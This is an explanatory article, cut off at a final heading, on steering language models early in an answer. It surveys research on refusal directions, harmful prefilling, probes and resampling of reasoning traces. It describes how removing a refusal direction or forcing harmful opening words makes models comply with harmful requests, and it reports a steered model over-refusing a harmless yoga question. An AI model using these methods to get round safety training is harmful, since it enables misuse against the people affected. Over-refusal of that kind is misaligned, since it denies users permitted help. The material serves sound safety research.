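# Steering a language model early in its answer: effects on refusal and on neighbouring abilities

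## What it means to steer a model early

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. While the model runs, a program alters some of the numbers the model computes as it produces its next word. The text might become more cheerful, for example, or the model might refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. Steering a model early means making this change near the start of the answer, or even before its first word, and letting the model continue from there. Inserting a word or short phrase at the same point can have a similar effect.

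Much of the research concerns refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes such as burglary and fraud, but attackers have found many ways around that training. If the opening of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses, a small edit there might make the model safer without affecting its other abilities. An attacker could also reverse the edit to make the model less likely to refuse.

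### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models use the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces as the standard architecture for large language models. These models produce text from left to right. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and that token joins the input for the next step. The model doesn't erase earlier tokens, so each new token depends on all of them, including any bad ones.

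*Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes two phases of inference. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, stores intermediate results for later use, and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Steering the first token therefore requires editing the prompt's hidden states, usually those at its last few tokens. In a chat model, these are formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply.

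A hidden state is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the four models in Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state starts as a fixed entry from a lookup table. In each successive layer, attention adds information from the hidden states of that token and the tokens before it, and a small feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on that token alone. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

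"Early" could mean near the start of the text or in the model's first layers. Early steering refers to position in the text. The two are easy to confuse because every edit is made at both a token and a layer, and the best layer can depend on the token. For example, *What's the plan?* (2026) describes attempts to steer models towards a particular rhyme by editing either the last word of a line of verse or the line break right after it. Steering at the line break worked only in some models and only in some middle layers, while editing the last word worked in all of them, in earlier layers.

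An edit to a single hidden state can affect the rest of the text in two ways. It may change the next token. It also changes the results stored for that position, from the edited layer upwards, and attention uses those results at every later token. An edit at the fifth token can therefore affect the fiftieth, even if it doesn't change the word produced at the fifth step. An inserted token can affect later text in both ways too, but its effect starts at the lowest layer.

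Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the request, before they give the final answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) explains that this changes where refusal can be determined. In a chat model with no trace, the outcome has to be fixed at the boundary between prompt and reply, since the first words are already "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". With a trace, it could become fixed at that boundary, anywhere in the trace, or where the trace ends and the answer begins. "Early" is therefore ambiguous even as a position in the text, because the first word of the visible answer may come after hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

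### Making and applying a steering vector

To build a steering vector, a researcher gathers texts that show a behaviour and texts that show its opposite, runs the model on both sets, and records the hidden states at one layer and one kind of position. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of multiple-choice questions that differed only in the final answer letter, which stood for the behaviour in one version and its opposite in the other. Subtracting the model's activations on one version from its activations on the other therefore cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour.

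Steering adds a multiple of the vector to a hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets how hard the edit pushes, and a negative α pushes the other way.

In a toy model with two numbers per hidden state, two harmful requests that the model refuses give the states (5, 3) and (7, 5), with average (6, 4). Two harmless requests that it answers give (2, 1) and (4, −1), with average (3, 0). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, v = (6, 4) − (3, 0) = (3, 4), and its length is 5. In this toy model, v is a refusal direction, meaning that adding it makes refusal more likely. Adding v with α = 1 to a new harmless request's hidden state of (2, 1) moves it to (5, 5).

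To measure how much refusal is in each state, we divide v by its length to get r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then multiply each number in the state by the matching number in r̂ and add the products. Before the edit, the new request's state had 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along this direction, close to the harmless average of 1.8. After the edit, it had 7, close to the harmful average of 6.8.

Removing a direction is a different operation. It measures how much of the direction a state contains and subtracts exactly that much:

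h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

For the state (2, 1) this gives (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of the direction. The contrast with adding is clearest with a second state that starts with more of it:

| Starting state | Units along r̂ | After adding v | After subtracting v | After removing r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5), 7 units | (−1, −3), −3 units | (0.8, −0.6), 0 units |
| (10, 5) | 10 | (13, 9), 15 units | (7, 1), 5 units | (4, −3), 0 units |

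Adding and subtracting shift every state by the same 5 units. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of the additive method. The shift doesn't depend on how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the same α can have quite different results. Removal instead brings every state to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. In the toy model, harmless requests average 1.8, so removal moves a typical harmless state slightly below its normal value.

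Adding a direction and removing it also test different things. The direction is enough to produce refusal if adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and refusal depends on the direction if removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones.

α alone is of little use for comparing studies, because hidden states vary in length between layers and models. A vector of a given length may overwhelm the hidden states at one layer and barely change them at another. Raj therefore reports steering strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered hidden states at that layer. If the toy model's hidden states had an average length of 20, then α = 1, which adds a vector of length 5, would give a steering strength of 5/20, or 0.25.

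### Why one token can redirect an answer

Take a harmful request and an imaginary chat model with these odds:

```
first token      second token       chance that the answer is a refusal
"I"     0.90 ─┬─ "cannot"  0.70 ─── 0.98
              └─ "can't"   0.30 ─── 0.98
"Sure"  0.10 ─── ","       1.00 ─── 0.04
```

The model refuses with probability 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.04, or about 0.89. If an edit to the last hidden state of the prompt lowers the probability of "I" to 0.30, raises that of "Sure" to 0.70, and changes nothing else in the tree, the probability of refusal drops to about 0.32. The first token in this tree is therefore a decision point, a position where changing the next token or hidden state greatly changes the probability of the final outcome. The second token on the "I" branch is not a decision point, because swapping "cannot" for "can't" doesn't change the outcome.

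Real models do have such forks. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for them by resampling, which means cutting a text short and generating many continuations to see how the outcome varies. They used answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 30 questions in each of seven tasks. At every token, they swapped in each alternative that had at least a 5% chance and generated 30 continuations. In one answer about an actress, the likely result held steady until the 34th token, where the model could write "Robin" or "Mia". It wrote "Mia", which was wrong, and the rest of the answer followed from that. Some forks occurred at much odder tokens, such as an opening bracket.

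On several tasks, however, most of the forks fell in the middle of the answer, and on three tasks many came close to the end. How common they were also depended on the task. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a letter-joining puzzle and in none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle. These results show that the first tokens don't necessarily matter most, even though everything else comes after them. They leave open where refusals fork, because the tasks were reasoning questions and stories, given to a model that is now old.

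After a bad token, a model tends not to drift back to a refusal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to continue whatever course the text has already taken. They gave two base models (models without safety training) 256 harmful instructions, each with a written refusal and a written harmful answer, and measured how probable each next word was. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, so either kind is easy to continue once begun.

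A model can sometimes resist steering. According to *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stops partway through a steered answer, writes that something is wrong, and returns to the user's question while the steering is still on. Smaller models rarely do this.

### Outcomes and measures

The outcome of interest is usually either refusal, where the model declines the request, or compliance, where it does what the user asked. Which is better depends on the request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that a model complies with. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) induced over-refusal by adding a refusal direction to Google's Gemma 7B. When asked for three benefits of yoga, the steered model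 declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Answering such questions is an example of a neighbouring behaviour, one close to the target that steering should leave unchanged. When scoring answers, Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". They used a separate classifier to judge whether the answer was safe, since an answer without the stock phrases may still contain nothing harmful.

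Two statistics come up repeatedly. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a score predicts an outcome. Suppose a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, scores every request, with higher scores predicting refusal. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen request that ended in refusal has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that ended in compliance. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off score, so a developer can't tell from a high AUROC how many harmless requests a particular cut-off would flag.

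Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two language models, it is the average log ratio of their probabilities for each possible next token, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If a safety-trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while its base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.15. If the two models split 0.60 to 0.40 and 0.55 to 0.45 at some later token, it is about 0.005. Computing the divergence at each token shows where training has changed the model's predictions within an answer.

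### Four results from 2023 and 2024

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in August 2023, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it at the start of the user's prompt, so the steering was early and brief in the strict sense. With a wedding vector added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, the model mentioned weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. The same vector had a negligible effect on a test of general knowledge. However, in tests that steered larger models towards positive or negative film reviews, a standard measure of disfluency rose to between 1.5 and 3 times its normal level. Turner and colleagues did not examine the effect on reasoning.

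Panickssery and colleagues revised the method within months, arguing that a vector from one pair worked inconsistently across behaviours and prompts. Their contrastive activation addition, which later papers often cite as Rimsky, averages over hundreds of pairs. They also changed where the vector is added, applying it at every token after the prompt, so the more reliable method steers the whole answer. It worked best around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller of their two models, and large multipliers degraded the text.

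On multiple-choice questions, adding the refusal vector to the larger model raised the average probability of the refusing option from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. Adding the vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, should have raised the probability of the sycophantic option but slightly lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) later reported that early optimism about steering faded as results turned out to vary with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes much of this unreliability to training pairs whose differences point in inconsistent directions.

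In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied the averaging idea to refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged hidden states over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed a candidate vector for every layer and every formatting token after the instruction, and kept the one that worked best on held-out requests. Removing that one direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

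The effect could depend heavily on context. When the direction was removed permanently through an equivalent change to the weights, Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% on a standard test without its default system prompt, and 22.6% with it. The addition applied at every token, and the removal at every token and every layer, so the result shows that refusal can depend on one direction but not when in the text it does so. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

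The same month, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined where in an answer safety training has its effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they measured the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base models at each token position in harmful answers, and found it concentrated in the first few tokens. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. Forcing it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1% without any safety training. Conversely, forcing a safety-trained model to start from the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised its attack success rate from near zero to over 50%.

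Lyu and colleagues attribute this result of training to the way it adjusts a model in proportion to how far its predictions are from the target text. If the model gives the target token probability p, the push on that token's score is 1 − p. At the first word of a refusal, where a base model might give p = 0.05, the push is 0.95. By the tenth word, the base model can continue the refusal unaided, so p is much higher and little remains to learn. Their formal proof assumes that p approaches 1. The probabilities they measured were nearer 0.5, which they count as support for a softer version of the claim. That seems right, because a push of 0.5 is smaller than 0.95 but not negligible.

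Two later papers qualify the view that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, showed that a model well into a harmful answer still carries a usable signal of harm, and that reinserting the formatting tokens that normally open its reply can bring refusal back. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a training method that spreads the change over a written assessment of the request, so the concentration on the first few tokens results from how developers have trained models and is not fixed.

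### Three claims to keep apart

People who argue for steering early tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a probe on early hidden states, at the end of the prompt or in the first few tokens of the answer, can predict whether the model will refuse. The second is that early edits have more leverage, meaning that the same edit changes the final outcome more when applied early than late. Testing this requires applying the same edit at different positions in the text, at the same strength and for the same number of tokens. The third is that a brief edit leaves neighbouring behaviour intact.

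A model's hidden states can predict its answer best at a point where steering can barely change it. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, steered Llama-3.2 3B Instruct towards a different answer to a word problem about profit and loss, starting from each token in turn. Steering worked fairly well until the 114th token, where the model wrote "loss", and almost never worked after that. Yet the hidden states that best separated the possible answers, with about 80% accuracy, came from around the 200th token, when the model had probably already written its answer.

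Steering in that experiment continued from its starting point to the end of the text, so starting earlier also meant more steering. The extra steering could explain a gradual decline but not a sudden drop at one word. The steering analysis covered only four questions, which is enough to show that the two can separate but not how often they do.

An early refusal signal can also be misleading. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some poorly aligned reasoning models, the hidden states point strongly to refusal until the last tokens before the answer, where the signal drops sharply. A probe applied early in such a reasoning trace would wrongly predict a refusal.

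The claim about neighbouring behaviour needs its own evidence, because a brief edit touches few hidden states but can still change the whole answer, as the change at one token did in the tree above. The same change could also turn a helpful answer to a question about yoga into a refusal. An edit might also leave neighbouring behaviours intact only because it is too weak to do anything, so a test of side effects means little unless the same edit, at the same strength, has been shown to change the target behaviour.

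## When refusal becomes predictable in unaltered runs

Researchers can test whether early hidden states predict refusal without steering the model, by recording those states and checking which answers turn out to be refusals. Two studies of unaltered reasoning models seem to reach opposite conclusions. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that the outcome can largely be predicted before the model writes any visible reasoning, and that the reasoning rarely changes it. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the reasoning trace itself affects whether the model refuses. Much of the conflict arises because Ri and colleagues use their probe to compare different requests, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compare repeated runs of the same request.

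### Predicting the outcome from the first token

In a chat model without a reasoning trace, the first few tokens usually reveal a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that detects refusals by comparing those tokens with known refusal openings.

The first word of a reasoning trace does not indicate whether the model will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on text written by that larger model). The vast majority of responses began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused.

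The hidden state at that first word is far more informative. Ri and colleagues studied four reasoning models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave each model 2,500 harmful requests written to get past safety training, and 6,750 harmless requests of the kind that models often refuse by mistake. Each model answered each request once. Four classifiers judged each final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

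The probe was a logistic regression on the last-layer hidden state of the trace's first token. It was always tested on requests that had played no part in its training. For comparison, they trained a second probe on the first word alone. The AUROCs, with harmful and harmless requests pooled, were:

| Model | Probe on the first hidden state | Probe on the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
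| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The paper's headline range is 0.84 to 0.95, which doesn't match the pooled figures and probably comes from scoring the harmful and harmless requests separately. Separate scoring is the stricter test, because a pooled probe can score higher by recognising harmful requests, without any further information about refusal. That gain can't be large, since the models' refusal rates imply that a predictor based only on which pool a request came from would have an AUROC of roughly 0.55 to 0.65.

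Ri and colleagues also report the probe's balanced accuracy, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. This is the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliant answers that the probe classifies correctly at a chosen cut-off. So although the probe ranks requests well, a system that used its predictions would still have an error rate of 12% to 24%, averaged over the two outcomes.

To find where the signal comes from, they trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions from the start of the user's request to the end of the prompt. Prediction was weak over most of the request and improved sharply near the end. Some improvement is unavoidable, since a hidden state halfway through a request can't reflect the second half, but the abruptness suggests that the models gather information about the whole request at the end of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues had taken their refusal directions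 from the same region in chat models.

These results don't show that the signal causes refusal. The probe might be detecting the topic of a request or the way it is disguised, either of which could correlate with refusal in these datasets. The comparison with the first word doesn't rule this out, because it leaves out the words of the request. A classifier given only the request might do nearly as well as the probe. Testing whether the signal affects refusal requires editing it, and later experiments show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much an edit will change the model's behaviour.

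Readability also varies along the trace in a way that is easy to misread. Ri and colleagues measured how far apart the refusing and complying runs lay at each point, using a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio:

J = (distance between the two group averages)² / (total variance within the groups)

If the averages are 4 units apart and the variance is 8, J is 2. If the averages stay the same but the variance rises to 32, J falls to 0.5. In all four models, J was high at the first token, dropped through the body of the trace, and rose again at the end. Five more models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. One likely reason for the drop is that hidden states in the middle of a trace mostly reflect whatever the model is writing about, which differs a lot from run to run. Resampling from the middle of the trace shows that the drop doesn't mean the outcome is open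 again.

### How settled the outcome is after a fifth of the trace

Ri and colleagues generated eight traces for each request and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they sampled eight final answers. If a share q of the eight were refusals, the continuation variance at that cut was

4q(1 − q)

averaged over the traces. It is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 4 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.44.

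A fair coin would score 0.875 on this measure and not 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. Suppose the true chance of refusal is p. The observed share q equals p on average, but it varies from sample to sample with variance p(1 − p)/8. The average of q² is therefore p² + p(1 − p)/8, and the average of q(1 − q) is

p − p² − p(1 − p)/8 = 7/8 × p(1 − p)

With p = 1/2, multiplying by 4 gives 4 × 7/8 × 1/4 = 0.875.

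All four models scored below 0.2 after 20% of the trace, and lower at later cuts. Most of the cut traces therefore led to the same outcome nearly every time, but some may have remained unpredictable. An average of 0.2 could result if 23% of the cut traces were equally likely to end in refusal or not, and the other 77% each always led to a single outcome.

The first cut, at 20%, also comes after a lot of text. In a 2,000-token trace, it comes after 400 tokens, or perhaps 20 sentences, whereas early steering often means editing a single token. The measurement therefore doesn't show whether the outcome settled at the first word, in the first sentence or just before the cut.

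Ri and colleagues describe sampling final answers from each shortened trace, and in a related test of reasoning length they made the model answer as soon as its trace was cut. If they did the same here, low variance shows that answers given at that point would agree, but not that the missing 80% of the reasoning would have made no difference. The test of reasoning length suggests that it would sometimes have changed the outcome. As the traces got longer, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Pushing a model to reason beyond its natural stopping point changed little.

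They also compared answers with reasoning on and off, taking 32 answers per request in each condition and recording the majority outcome. Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same outcome, depending on the model and the pool. Where the outcome changed, the models mostly made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied with more requests of both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

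Comparing majority outcomes misses some changes, such as a rise in refusals from 55% to 95%. Ri and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time counting any shift in refusal rate, and reached much the same conclusion, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception. So reasoning didn't reliably make these models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But it did change the majority outcome for as many as three requests in ten, which would be unlikely if the reasoning trace had no influence.

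### Apparent changes of mind

A safety concern can appear in a trace, be dismissed, and then reappear. To test whether these shifts affect the answer, Ri and colleagues took 500 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and generated four traces for each. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Wherever the leaning switched, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after the switch and sampled 100 final answers from each cut.

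The text switched direction in only 15% to 34% of traces. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the share of refusals, and about three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

These figures probably overstate how often a real switch has no effect. The three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a mislabelled sentence can produce a false switch. With 100 answers on each side, the test would also usually miss a change from 50% to 60%. Even so, wavering text is weak evidence that the outcome is still open.

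Of the switches that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% pushed the answer in the direction the text implied. The share of switches that had such an effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.20 switches per trace, of which 0.10, or about one in twelve, had a significant effect. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.32 switches per trace, of which 0.09, or more than one in four, had a significant effect.

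### Several traces for the same request

Continuation variance misses differences between traces of the same request. If four of a request's eight traces always end in refusal and the other four always end in compliance, every trace scores 0, even though the model refuses the request half the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues designed their main comparison to catch such cases.

They studied Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which the other study also used, along with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their dataset combined 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five standard collections, and for this comparison they added 500 more borderline ones. Each model produced five traces per request and five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per request. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

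For each request, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores over all the answers together and within each trace. In their example with two traces, every answer that follows trace A scores 0 and every answer that follows trace B scores 1. The standard deviation is 0 within each trace and 0.5 over all the answers, because the overall mean is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 away from it. The choice of trace therefore accounts for all of the variation in this example.

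| Model | Average spread over all answers | Average spread with the trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall comes from the way the spread is calculated. For a request with 24 refusals and one stray answer that scores 1, the spread over all 25 answers is about 0.20. Within traces, it is 0.40 for the trace with the stray answer and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. The spread falls by more than half, although a single stray answer is no evidence that the trace matters. The averages in the table therefore exaggerate the trace's influence somewhat, particularly where a model nearly always gives the same kind of answer.

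The requests that split between traces but not within them are much better evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests with a spread of at least 0.43 over all answers and at most 0.03 within traces. In practice, all five answers from each trace agreed, but the traces disagreed with one another. If every answer were an independent coin flip, the chance of five unanimous traces would be (1/16)⁵, or about one in a million. Yet they found at least 32 such requests for each model they went on to examine.

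For these requests, the text of the trace must determine whether the model refuses. Every run starts from the same prompt and therefore the same hidden states, and the runs diverge only because sampling picks different tokens. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a steering experiment. It steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal while the model wrote its trace, then turned the steering off and kept the text. The trace alone preserved 48% of the effect.

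Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model's refusal in all 25 answers doesn't show that it was bound to refuse from the end of the prompt. It may instead have reached the same conclusion during each trace.

### Early in one model, gradual in another

Yamaguchi and colleagues randomly sampled 32 of these high-variance requests for each of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, to find where in the trace the outcome becomes predictable. They cut each trace after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each cut. This allows later reasoning to change the result, which forcing an answer at the cut would not.

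The spread of outcomes dropped sharply near the start of the trace in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after a single sentence, but fell gradually over the whole trace in GPT-OSS-20B.

On average, uncertainty about the final outcome can't rise as text is added, and none remains by the end of the answer, so only the speed of its fall is informative. The range of likely next tokens also tends to shrink as an answer grows, as Yang (2026) found across various tasks in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Replacing the text so far with random tokens widened the range, but it shrank again as the model wrote on. This happened in both base models and models trained as assistants.

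The contrast between the two models may come from their training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it in its trace. DeepSeek's distilled models learned to imitate about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, with no documented safety training of their own. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce text that looks like deliberation without serving the same function. Ri and colleagues found a larger share of consequential switches in GPT-OSS-20B, which fits this explanation. But the two models also differ in size, and the researchers picked the requests separately for each model, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

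### Near-identical openings, opposite outcomes

Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from the early-collapsing model's own traces, gave each one back to the model as the start of a new trace, and generated 15 completions. Because a model's hidden states depend only on the text so far, supplying a sentence puts the model in the same state as if it had written the sentence itself. They also gave the same sentences to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the average scores for some of the openings, where 0 is refusal and 1 is full compliance.

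| Request | Part of the opening sentence | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Identity theft | "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create a hoax website" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website | "the user is asking me to create a hoax website" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
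| Insults for a classmate | "I need to come up with some comments" | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Insults for a classmate | "the user is asking for help to come up with eight insulting comments" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues stress how close in meaning these sentences are. Still, openings that present the request as somebody else's question seem mostly to lead to refusal, while those that take it up as the model's own task seem mostly to lead to compliance. The pattern isn't strict. For a request about stealing personal information, an opening about "how someone might steal" it scored 0.86 and one about "how to steal" it scored 0.48, though both were in the first person.

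The results carried over well from one model to the other. Since both learned from DeepSeek-R1, they may have inherited the same associations between openings and outcomes, but nobody has run the test on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Developers who work on safety with small distilled models should probably be wary of assuming their findings hold elsewhere.

Each opening sentence here is a decision point like those described earlier, but a whole sentence long. The experiment can't show which word matters. All six openings above begin with "Okay, so", which means the difference must arise at the third word or later.

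### What resampling can and cannot locate

Bigelow and colleagues call a single-token decision point a "forking token". A token qualifies if the distribution of final outcomes changes abruptly at its position in the text the model wrote, or if the model could plausibly have written a different token there that would have led to very different outcomes.

The distinction matters because an answer can run smoothly and still come close to a different result. GPT-3.5's answers to the coin-flip puzzle contained no abrupt changes, but Bigelow and colleagues estimated that, on average, an answer had only a 20% chance of reaching its end without the model drawing a token that would have greatly changed the outcome. Each such token was unlikely, but the chances added up over the length of the answer. A steering edit that forces one of these tokens can therefore greatly change the outcome, even where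 the unedited model would rarely choose it.

Their original study used 30 continuations for each alternative token, so its estimates were quite noisy. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), used 200 for each of 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for two of them. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With that many samples, most of the apparent jumps disappeared. The chance of each outcome stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches and changed sharply at a few forking points.

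Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations. For a 50–50 outcome, the standard error is about 0.16 with ten continuations and 0.035 with 200. The sentence-by-sentence results from Yamaguchi and colleagues are based on ten continuations, so a change of 0.2 between neighbouring sentences in one trace could easily be chance. Their averages over 32 requests are much more reliable, as is the difference between openings that scored 0.98 and 0.00.

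Wide spacing between resampled positions also makes forking points harder to detect. In the follow-up study, the error near these points more than doubled when the gap grew from 4 tokens to 16, and the method effectively missed the fork at gaps of 32 tokens or more. Cuts at every 20% of a trace are coarser still, so they can show that an outcome has settled by a certain point but not which token settled it.

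The follow-up didn't cover refusal either, so the evidence that a few positions can decide a refusal comes from the opening-sentence experiment.

### How both findings can be true

A probe on the first token can perform very well and still fail to distinguish two runs of the same request. That token's hidden state depends only on the prompt and the token itself, so if both runs begin with "Okay", their hidden states are identical and the probe must give them the same score, even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. The near-chance results for the first word suggest that this token seldom distinguishes refusing from complying runs in the four models that Ri and colleagues studied.

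An invented example shows how much uncertainty a good AUROC can leave. Suppose a model always refuses 35% of requests, always answers another 35%, and has an even chance of refusing each of the remaining 30%. Each request is run once, and a probe perfectly estimates its chance of refusal. Half the runs end in refusal, and the even-chance requests account for 30% of the refusals and 30% of the compliant runs.

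Now pick a refusal and a compliant run at random. With probability 0.7 the refusal comes from a request that the model always refuses, and the probe ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.3 it comes from a coin-flip request. In that case the probe is right if the compliant run comes from a request the model always answers (0.7), and it has to guess if both runs come from coin-flip requests (0.3). The AUROC is

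0.7 + 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.955

The balanced accuracy would be 0.85. Both values are close to what Ri and colleagues measured, yet in this example the outcome of 30% of requests can't be predicted from the first token any better than chance. The probe results neither show nor rule out that the same is true of real models.

The same problem arises with mathematical reasoning. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) notes that a checker that can tell easy problems from hard ones may still be unable to choose between two possible next steps in the same solution. It therefore trains and tests the checker on alternatives that share the same text up to that point. A refusal probe could be tested in a similar way, on refusing and complying runs of the same request, but the first-token results don't include such a test.

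How much variation is left for the trace to explain depends on the model. If a model gave fixed answers to most requests and treated the rest as coin flips, the overall spreads that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured would mean that about 9% of requests were coin flips for GPT-OSS-20B, 21% for Qwen3-8B, and over 40% for the two DeepSeek models. These figures are rough, because many slightly uncertain requests could produce the same spread as a few coin flips, and compliant answers also vary in helpfulness. Still, for the two models in both studies, most of the outcome seems to depend on the request, which a first-token probe can read.

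Yamaguchi and colleagues followed 32 of 2,446 requests (1.3%) sentence by sentence, deliberately choosing ones whose outcome depended on the trace. More requests may have met that criterion, but the group would still be unusual, so the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B is weak evidence about that model's ordinary refusals. Similarly, average variance over thousands of requests can be low even if a few could end in either refusal or compliance, because the easy cases dominate the average.

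When the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers a request, a probe at the end of the prompt can predict the outcome, and an edit has to overcome a strong tendency. Small changes in the opening sentence can be enough to change the outcome of a request that could go either way, at least in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But a probe at the first token can't identify which runs of such a request need the edit. The probe would have to use a hidden state from a few words later, once the runs have begun to differ.

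## Experiments that edit one hidden state early in the reasoning

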